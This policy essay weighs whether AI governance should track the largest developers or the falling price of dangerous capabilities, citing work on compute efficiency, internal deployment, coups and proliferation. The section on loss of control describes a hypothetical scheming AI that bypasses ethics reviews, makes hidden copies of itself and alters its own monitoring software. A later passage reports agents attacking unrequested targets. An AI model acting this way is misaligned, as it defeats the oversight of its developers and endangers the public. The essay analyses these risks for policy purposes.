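# Should AI Governance Track the Largest Systems or the Cheapest Widespread Capability?

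## What a regulator could measure: the largest system or the price of a capability

AI governance covers the laws, standards and trade rules governments use to try to limit harm from AI systems. To decide where these rules apply, a government can identify the few developers who use the most computing power and regulate them, because their systems will probably be the first to have new and dangerous abilities. Or it can track the cost of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, because more people could misuse it as the cost falls.

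Whether a government measures the largest systems or the price of a capability matters because the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance falls fast. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The largest developers meanwhile kept spending more, so a system can drop far down the ranking by size and still do everything it did at the top. If dangerous capabilities stayed expensive, the choice of measure would hardly matter, because anyone who could afford such a capability would also be among the largest developers.

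### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also uses "compute" for the chips themselves and their speed, and these different meanings are a common source of confusion. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, separates the quantity of work, in FLOP, from the rate, in FLOP per second, by treating the first as a stock and the second as a flow. A machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does 86,400 times that many in a day.

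Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models and chips, lists the training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The newest models have probably passed it, since frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, but developers seldom publish the figure. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases its cost estimates on a data-centre chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Running at a third of that speed, 100,000 of these chips would take about six months to complete a run of Grok 4's size.

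A training run produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights or parameters. Training adjusts them over billions or trillions of examples until the model's output is good enough. Developers have traditionally used most of the compute in a first stage, pre-training, and then refined the result in post-training. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer pays for the training compute once.

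Inference is running the trained model each time someone uses it, and it also takes compute. A short answer takes very little compared with the training run, but the total adds up across a billion users. Inference also takes more compute when the model works through a problem in many written steps before answering, as "reasoning" models do. Much of the recent progress at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time, and their developers) has come from post-training and this extra compute during inference, and less from making models bigger.

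Other people can get a frontier ability without paying for a frontier training run, for example when the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then download, change and run this open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer who keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet can still refuse customers or block requests.

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), works even when the teacher's weights stay private. Frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains, but a competitor can also distill them and gain abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it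 cannot push the frontier forward by itself, but it can shorten the lag between a frontier model reaching some level of performance and a widely available model matching it.

### Three meanings of "largest"

The largest training run, the largest deployment and the largest company need not belong to the same developer.

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, a single number that a developer can forecast before the training run starts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and a British code still in preparation. All three use training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference. A developer could run a hundred times as many copies of a model without coming any closer to a training-compute threshold.

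The largest deployment is the AI system that one organisation runs with the most inference compute, whether for customers or for itself. Outsiders can only estimate this compute, and usually only for a company as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference, for around a billion users, and research and development. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. The definition includes an organisation's own use because some heavy use never reaches a customer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's own researchers have lately been doubling their use of coding agents (systems that write and test software with little supervision) about every month, measured at the prices outside customers would pay.

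Then there is the company. Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip:

| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
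| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders can't be confident which fleet was larger. SpaceXAI, in the bottom row, probably had the smallest fleet of the five, but it had carried out the largest known training run, for Grok. By November 2026 it also had the largest known data centre, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and it rents out some of its capacity to companies including Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A rule aimed at "the largest" would have to specify whether it means the owner of the chips or the user.

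A big company also doesn't necessarily have a big training run, because most research compute is used for other work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. OpenAI could have doubled its spending on this other work without making its largest run any bigger.

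Even the company measure leaves out much of the AI compute in use. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five developers together probably used less than half.

### Cheap to train and cheap to run

The price of a capability is the cost, at a given time, of training or running a model that reaches a fixed level of performance. Whether the training price or the running price matters depends on who wants the capability and what they can already get.

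The price of training matters to anyone who has to build the model themselves, such as a government that other countries' developers will not serve. Once somebody publishes the weights of a model with the capability, that price is no longer a good measure of access. The first developer may have paid $100 million for training, but the next user pays only for the chips and electricity to run the model, or pays a company to run it for them. The price of running a model also fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025 at equal performance, according to Epoch AI.

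The two prices can move in opposite directions. A developer can spend more on training to distill a large model into a small one, which makes every later answer cheaper. Or it can get better results from a modest model by letting it work longer on each question, which saves on training but makes each answer more expensive.

A capability can also cost the next developer less than it cost the first. Denain and Wu argue that because most of the leader's R&D spending is exploration, a follower who learns which ideas worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, followers should put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. The evidence for this is thin. The share was about 10% at OpenAI, 23% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, also Chinese, so MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai looks much like OpenAI.

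The price of a capability is harder for a regulator to measure than the size of the largest system. A developer can add up the operations it used to train a system, but to price a capability, somebody has to choose a test for it, set a passing score, and find the cheapest model anywhere that passes. The result will also tend to come late, because nobody knows that a capability has become cheap until someone has produced it cheaply.

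### How the same gains move both quantities

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how the largest systems and the cheap ones are connected. It has two steps. Money buys operations, and how many operations a dollar buys depends on the hardware. Operations then produce performance, and how much performance they produce depends on the algorithms. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in the longer first version of the paper, write this with functions. If *i* is the money invested in training compute, *H* the conversion from money to operations and *A* the conversion from operations to performance, then performance is

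*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)) = *C*(*i*).

The combined function *C* is called compute efficiency. It improves over time because chips do more work per dollar and algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Any given sum *i* therefore yields a higher *p* next year than it does this year.

Everything else in the model follows from that inequality, which describes two effects. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model each year, for everyone, including whoever has the largest budget. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less money over time, so more people can afford it. On a graph of performance against spending, both effects are the same shift of the curve, up and to the left. In the model, any efficiency gain that makes old capabilities cheaper therefore also makes the leaders' next system better.

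Pilz and colleagues consider when three kinds of actor would gain access to a new capability: large investors trying to advance the frontier, secondary actors such as smaller companies with limited budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little money. They suppose that a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. Performance here is a narrow technical score, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write working code, and it may appear quite suddenly as the score improves. At first nobody can reach X. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor can, after another the secondary actor can, and eventually the individual can too.

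In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a case in which a smaller company reaches dangerous capability X just as the leader, a large investor, reaches a more dangerous one, Y. They call the time between the leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its wider spread a critical period, which they expect to usually be short. They advise governments both to oversee the leaders closely and to prepare for the spread.

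I would not lean on the model for more than the order of events. Its curves are conceptual, and the paper makes no claim about their slopes, so it cannot tell a government whether the critical period lasts six months or six years. It also rests on three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues go on to relax:

- Each actor's spending stays constant. In reality the leaders have raised theirs much faster than anyone else, from about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million or so for GPT-4 in 2023. This widens their lead.
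- Everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains. But leaders keep their better algorithms to themselves (OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 and disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4), and some design their own chips. This widens the lead too.
- People can use only the models they train themselves. Paid access, theft and above all the publication of weights break this assumption, and they work in the other direction. An individual who downloads a model with Capability X has it at once, however much it would cost to train.

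The last assumption looks the least realistic of the three, and it is the one on which the orderly queue of actors depends.

The leaders' advantage can also disappear when a task has a performance ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further improvement is worth little. At a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping the leader while the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up. Large investors tend to encounter new capabilities first, but there are exceptions in specialised fields such as biology, where some capabilities never needed a large investor. The protein-structure model AlphaFold used about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

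### An illustrative example

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the price falls by two-thirds every year. Suppose also that the leader, the developer that first paid the $100 million, triples its spending every year. These are round numbers for illustration. Effective compute, in the last column, is the number of operations the leader would have needed to get the same result with the algorithms available at the start.

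| Year | Price of the original capability | Leader's spending | Leader's effective compute (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1 |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million | 9 |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million | 81 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion | 729 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $8.1 billion | 6,561 |

After four years the capability costs about $1.2 million, within reach of a small company, and the leader has about 6,600 times its original effective compute. That figure is 81 times 81. One factor of 81 is the leader's extra spending. The other is the efficiency gain, and it is the same 81 that brought the price down from $100 million. (The leader's model will not be 6,600 times better in any ordinary sense, because returns to compute diminish.)

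If the leader's spending stayed at $100 million and the laboratory's at $1 million, each would have 81 times its original effective compute after four years. The ratio between them would stay at a hundred to one, and the laboratory would always be about 4.2 years behind, because a price that falls threefold each year takes that long to fall by a factor of a hundred. If the leader instead triples its spending each year, the wait gets longer. The laboratory matches the leader's first system after 4.2 years, but matches the system from year two only 6.2 years after it appears. Publishing the model would end either wait immediately. In this example, old capabilities get cheaper at a steady rate while the distance to the frontier grows.

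The assumption about spending is reasonable. According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and total compute spending is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. This growth cannot continue indefinitely. The assumed threefold fall in price is more of a guess, because measured rates vary enormously between capabilities.

In the same example, a threshold on training operations set just below the original system would cover every later run by the leader but miss the $1.2 million copy. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. If chips account for that much of the threefold annual gain, algorithms must account for the rest by halving the operations needed each year. By year four, the cheap version would take about a sixteenth of the operations that the original took, while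 the leader's newest run would take about 400 times as many as the original.

### Three views and three instruments

People who accept all of this still disagree about what rules should target. Some want governments to concentrate on the largest developers and deployments. Others favour counterproliferation, policy that tries to keep a dangerous capability out of the hands of most actors. A third group thinks the capability will spread anyway and sees the leaders' head start as time to build defences, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. The policy instruments governments debate do not correspond neatly to these views. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It can be fixed or, as a relative threshold, move with the largest run to date. Export controls limit who abroad can obtain advanced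 chips, and sometimes models. Open-weight policy concerns whether and how developers may publish their models' weights. Much of the dispute about it is over marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

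## The case for tracking the largest developers and deployments

People who want governments to concentrate on the largest systems usually argue first that this gives regulators the earliest warning, because the largest investors usually reach new capabilities first. Capabilities can also change a great deal in a short time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI models struggled to write even one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. A government could have followed that change as it happened by watching only a handful of companies.

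Timing alone is a fairly weak argument for tracking the largest developers. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can add safeguards and refuse suspicious customers, so the first model with that ability need not be the first to cause harm with it. The stronger arguments concern what a developer does with a system before release, how much more the same model can do when run on many chips, and how hard a model is to control once it exists.

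### Use inside the laboratory

A developer's most capable system is often one it has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, expect AI companies to keep more of their best systems in-house, for two reasons. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do their work may be more profitable to use than to sell. Selling it also gives competitors access to it. The evidence for this trend is limited to a few known cases because companies publish very little about internal use.

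The internal version of a model can be more dangerous than the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their own researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read and change the company's code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

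Stix and colleagues worry most about the use of AI systems to automate AI research. If a system helps build a better one, its successor can be used for the same work and may do it faster. Their rough calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year the same performance takes a third of the training compute. Suppose a company then uses its new system for research, and the yearly gain rises to ninefold. Progress that used to take a year would now take six months, because the gain over half a year is √9 = 3.

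Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling, because two years of threefold gains also multiply to nine. Tripling the rate would mean a factor of 27 a year, and a year's progress at the old rate would take four months. More importantly, the speed-up is an assumption of the calculation, not a result. Progress would keep accelerating only if each new system sped up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

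There is now some evidence from inside the industry that AI is speeding up its own development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He can see internal results that outsiders can't check. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure what it means for the pace of capabilities. If the effect is large, a laboratory could pull far ahead of its rivals without selling anything, and a regulator who looked only at products would find out later than most.

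### How a developer could lose control

Stix and colleagues think people are most likely to lose control of an AI system in the same setting. They start from misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned system is scheming if it hides those goals and behaves well until it has a better opportunity to pursue them.

In one hypothetical example, a company gives a system the broad job of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, so the company gives it more compute and lets it run larger projects alone. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow the system down, and it gets better results by quietly working around them. Because the company rewards results, the habit grows stronger. Over time the system makes hidden copies of itself, alters the software that monitors it, and shapes the training of its successors. By the time anyone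 notices, millions of copies may be at work across the company and its partners.

Unlike many kinds of misuse, this scenario depends on size. The system needs a lot of compute, wide permissions and a role in training the next model, and at present only a frontier developer can provide all three. Someone who downloads the same model and runs it on one server provides none of them.

The scenario is hypothetical, and several safeguards would have to fail in a row. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen only incompetent scheming, in controlled tests. But the scenario could arise from a company rewarding results without looking closely at how the system got them, even if the system didn't start out wanting power.

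The law covers internal use only in part. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026:

- California's and New York's laws on frontier AI both mention internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Developers file quarterly summaries, which regulators have no independent way to verify.
- A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators enforce its rules only once a developer releases a system externally.
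- The EU's AI Act appears to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use. The developer decides which later changes are big enough to require a new assessment.

Other industries face scrutiny much earlier. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities, and drug companies have to submit trial protocols before testing. Kwon and Casper argue that the public has a stake in internal use even if every released product is safe, because what a company does with its best system today determines which products exist later and how soon.

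### The same model on eight chips and on a million

If a frontier developer or a thief publishes a model's weights, everyone has the same model. The owner of a large fleet of chips still has a big advantage, because every running copy needs its own compute.

A model with 200 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token (a word or part of a word), needs about 4×10¹¹ operations per token, because each active parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second might reach 10% of that while generating text, since it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. At that rate, it could generate 250 tokens a second, enough to run 2.5 copies of the model at 100 tokens a second each.

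| Chips | Copies running at once | Tokens a day | Time to do what a million chips do in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 170 million | 342 years |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 22 billion | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 million | 22 trillion | 1 day |

These are round assumptions, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. A smaller model or better use of the chips would raise the number of copies in every row by the same factor, so the largest fleet would still run 125,000 times as many copies as the smallest. A million chips is also realistic, since it is a little over half the capacity Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

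The value of the extra copies depends on the work. A search for security flaws in a million separate programs splits up almost perfectly, so the large fleet gets nearly its full advantage. A task gains much less if each step depends on the one before it. AI research is somewhere in between, because copies can try many ideas in parallel but their experiments need chips too.

### Control by a few people

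Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a workforce of this kind could remove an old check on political power. Anyone who wants to seize a government has so far needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader whose AI systems can do their jobs needs far fewer of them. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others, including armed forces, then adopt. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as planning, persuasion and cyberattack.

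Stix and colleagues describe a version of this inside an AI company. An executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next model begin using it for their own ends, perhaps gradually. Unlike ordinary corporate abuse, this might need no other employees to carry it out and leave no paper trail. They also describe a slower route, in which a government comes to depend on one company's AI for critical operations, and the company gains political influence without anyone planning it.

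Publishing the model would end the company's exclusive access to the weights, but the company would still have the million chips, and a secret loyalty could survive in every published copy.

A government would have to know what the largest fleets are doing as well as how big they are. Stix and colleagues point out that a company could make very rapid progress through better software alone, without building new data centres that outsiders could notice. To catch that, a government would need people or monitoring tools inside the companies.

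### Why training is the easiest place to act

A large training run is much easier to find and stop than later use of the model it produces. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for most AI work) to train, but only a few to run. If "a few" means eight, inspectors who miss the training run have to look for a group of GPUs 1,250 to 12,500 times smaller.

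Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. The plan in the paper has several parts:

- Governments prohibit training runs above a certain number of operations.
- They move all large clusters of AI chips into data centres where they can monitor them, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they go there too.
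- They restrict research that would make the limit useless, such as work on more efficient general-purpose training.
- Each country lets others check that it is complying.

People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous. Barnett defines that term broadly to include any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, any that could substantially help to build such a model, and any that somebody could modify to do either.

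The plan concentrates on training because it is so hard to prove that a finished model has been deleted. The weights of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save versions along the way. A developer could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival government. Barnett therefore classes developing a catastrophically dangerous model, and not only releasing it, as almost impossible to reverse.

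The industry's present structure makes the plan more practical than it sounds. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all of the most advanced chips. Governments can also restrict access to a model by giving orders to its developer, if the developer has kept the weights private. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in mid-2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have recalled the copies.

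Frontier training runs are also the source of many later cheap copies, because people can steal a frontier model's weights or distill it into a smaller model. Stopping or securing one large run can therefore prevent a lot of small-scale use that nobody could police afterwards.

Tracking large clusters works only as long as dangerous training requires them. Barnett cites estimates that efficiency gains cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and new methods could let a developer spread one run over many small sites. Barnett also thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, although the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Because nobody knows when restraint will become impossible, the paper recommends starting early with cheaper measures, such as tracking chips and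 developing ways to tell training from inference. These measures seem worthwhile even for a government that never intends to ban anything.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of one of the largest developers, asked for limits on companies like his own. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He cited the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

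Pacing, in his sense, doesn't mean stopping. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
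2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant problems, so he believes even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

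His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better versions of itself without human guidance), and pacing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

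The 14-day wait applies to internal use, the stage that existing laws cover least well, even if there is no release or sale. Two weeks is short, but Amodei notes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week delay would put a company at a disadvantage if it waited alone.

### Would oversight protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the industry shouldn't police itself. Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down and was preparing to go public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to his plan, which may be reassuring or suspicious. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei also wants the US government to mediate or narrowly permit safety talks between competitors that antitrust law might otherwise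 forbid. Companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could use the same meetings to protect their market.

Amodei is asking for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Constantin points out that the EU already has binding rules, which since August 2025 have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties don't limit how fast a company may develop AI, so they don't replace pacing, but they show that a government can impose duties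 on large developers without letting them set the terms.

Whether a rule entrenches the leading developers also depends on whom it slows down. A limit that binds only the leaders lets smaller competitors catch up, but one that stops everyone at the same level of capability would keep the leaders ahead, and expensive paperwork for small developers would entrench them further. The entrenchment objection is therefore mostly an argument for exempting small developers and keeping the companies from writing the rules.

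Barnett's paper advises governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large, easily tracked data centres instead. This would make a dangerous training run easier to spot. But the plan is harder to defend because it would also leave more of the world's compute under the control of a few large companies, which Davidson and colleagues fear. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to support outside supervision of the data centres' owners as well as their customers.

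Anthropic wants to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but Amodei concedes that leading also makes those companies race harder. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Amodei. He thinks the practices are badly inadequate and that a company could set the same example from second place. On this view, the leader's voluntary measures are too weak to count as oversight, which strengthens the case for compulsory ones.

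### What about the cheap copies?

The other main objection is that a regulator who watches only the largest developers will miss people using cheap copies. Supporters can answer that many of those copies come from a large developer's model, so better security and more careful release decisions would reduce the supply. They can also point to the fleet calculation, in which someone with eight chips has 20 copies of the model, while a large company or a government could run millions to look for the same weaknesses and fix them first. Amodei likewise expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

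These answers work best when an attacker needs scale or when defenders can act in time, and they help much less if 20 copies are enough to do the damage. A rule for today's largest developers also cannot recall weights that someone has already published, or cover a smaller developer who later trains an equally dangerous model from scratch at a fraction of the original cost.

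## The case for tracking and slowing the spread of cheap capability

If 20 copies of a model are enough to do serious damage, how many people can get 20 copies matters more than who owns the most chips. This is the main worry for supporters of counterproliferation. The government knows where to find a frontier developer, and the developer has a lot to lose. As the price of the same capability falls to a million dollars and then to a thousand, it reaches people the government has never heard of, any one of whom could cause a disaster if they wanted to.

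### Easy nukes

The best-known version of this argument predates today's AI models and covers technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He then imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easier way to build such a bomb, such as passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

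He argues that secrecy would have failed because other physicists would soon have had the same idea. Governments could have banned glass and seized batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened. In reality, only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties but also because the physics happened to make bombs expensive.

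Bostrom calls this kind of danger a Type-1 vulnerability. The technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, without much stronger policing, a few people would almost certainly use it to devastate civilisation. By "devastate" he means killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. His term for people who would do this even if it greatly harmed them is the "apocalyptic residual".

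The price at which a technology becomes this dangerous depends on how much harm one use can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ in that time that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years. A government that tracks prices would therefore need a different price threshold for each capability.

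Persuading or deterring potential attackers helps less than one might hope. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers a catastrophe would take. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents the catastrophe only if the number needed lies between the reduced total and the original one, which has about a 10% chance. If the range runs up to a million, the chance is about 5%.

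Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none does.

### The comparison with cryptography

Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, applies this worry to AI in a series of essays on the forum LessWrong. The first, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, argues that even human-level help from an AI model could let small groups acquire biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A lack of expertise has stopped such groups before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the money to produce anthrax but grew a vaccine strain that was harmless to people. An AI model with an expert's knowledge could have pointed out the mistake.

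Choussat expects dangerous models to spread unless governments make a large effort to stop it. Cheaper training lets more organisations build such models, which gives thieves more targets. In one of his scenarios, a law-abiding startup trains an AI biologist to discover drugs, and hackers steal an executive's login and use it to take the weights. They sell the model and a buyer eventually leaks it to everyone, so one company's poor security makes it available even to people who could never afford to train it.

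He thinks cryptography is a better guide to this future than nuclear weapons. Making and breaking codes used to require special machines or mainframe computers. In 1943, the US Navy paid $50,000 for each of its code-breaking machines, about $1 million today. Prices that high let governments control who did serious work in the field. Academic researchers published strong new methods in the late 1970s, including the RSA algorithm, but most people didn't own a computer powerful enough to run RSA until the early 1990s.

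By then the US government was struggling to keep control of encryption. It restricted exports of encryption software and proposed requiring backdoors so that it could always read private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts that the government even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer for releasing encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions. High prices had done much to limit the spread of encryption, and the law failed to limit it once prices fell.

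The loss of control turned out well because cryptography mostly favours defence. Encryption protects bank accounts and private messages, and Choussat thinks the government was wrong to withhold it. But he also imagines a world in which cheaper computers had helped people break codes more than they helped people strengthen them. In that world, every bank account and state secret would have become less safe each year, and publishing the methods would have been a disaster.

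The comparison is good evidence that controls on software weaken as computing gets cheaper. It can't show whether a similar failure would be harmful with AI, because some AI capabilities help defenders and others help attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan use the same history to warn against restrictions, since online shopping and banking came to depend on the software the government had tried to hold back.

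### What each fall in price adds to the risk

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a capability costs $100 million to train at first and gets two-thirds cheaper every year. Five actors can afford it at the start, and their number grows in inverse proportion to the price. Suppose also that each actor independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing it. The chance that none of *n* actors misuses it is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

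| Year | Price | Actors who can afford it | Chance of at least one misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | $33 million | 15 | 1.5% |
| 2 | $11 million | 45 | 4.4% |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 135 | 12.6% |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 405 | 33% |
| 5 | $0.4 million | 1,215 | 70% |

The risk in this example rises because the number of actors grows, not because anyone becomes more malicious. If better screening or deterrence halved each actor's chance of misuse to 0.05%, the total risk in year four would be 18% instead of 33%. A year later it would be 46%, because there would be three times as many actors.

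These numbers are invented, and several of the assumptions could easily be wrong:

- Nobody knows how many organisations have a given amount to spend and would spend it on this. The number of actors could grow much faster or slower than the price falls.
- The first five would probably be governments and large companies, and the four-hundredth might be a university or a cult. One figure of 0.1% for all of them is a convenience.
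- Misuse is probably not independent. Bostrom expects that one attack would put the idea into other people's heads. If attacks cluster like this while each actor's overall chance stays at 0.1%, at least one attack becomes less likely but several become more likely.
- Everyone has to pay the training price, which stops being true once someone publishes the weights.

The example also assumes that every misuse is equally harmful and that there are no defences. A 33% chance of misuse would hardly matter for a capability that lets someone send more convincing spam.

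### What a government would have to track

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls a particular dangerous ability a fixed-capability target. A government worried that AI could help a novice attack the power grid has to track that ability in every model that has it, however small.

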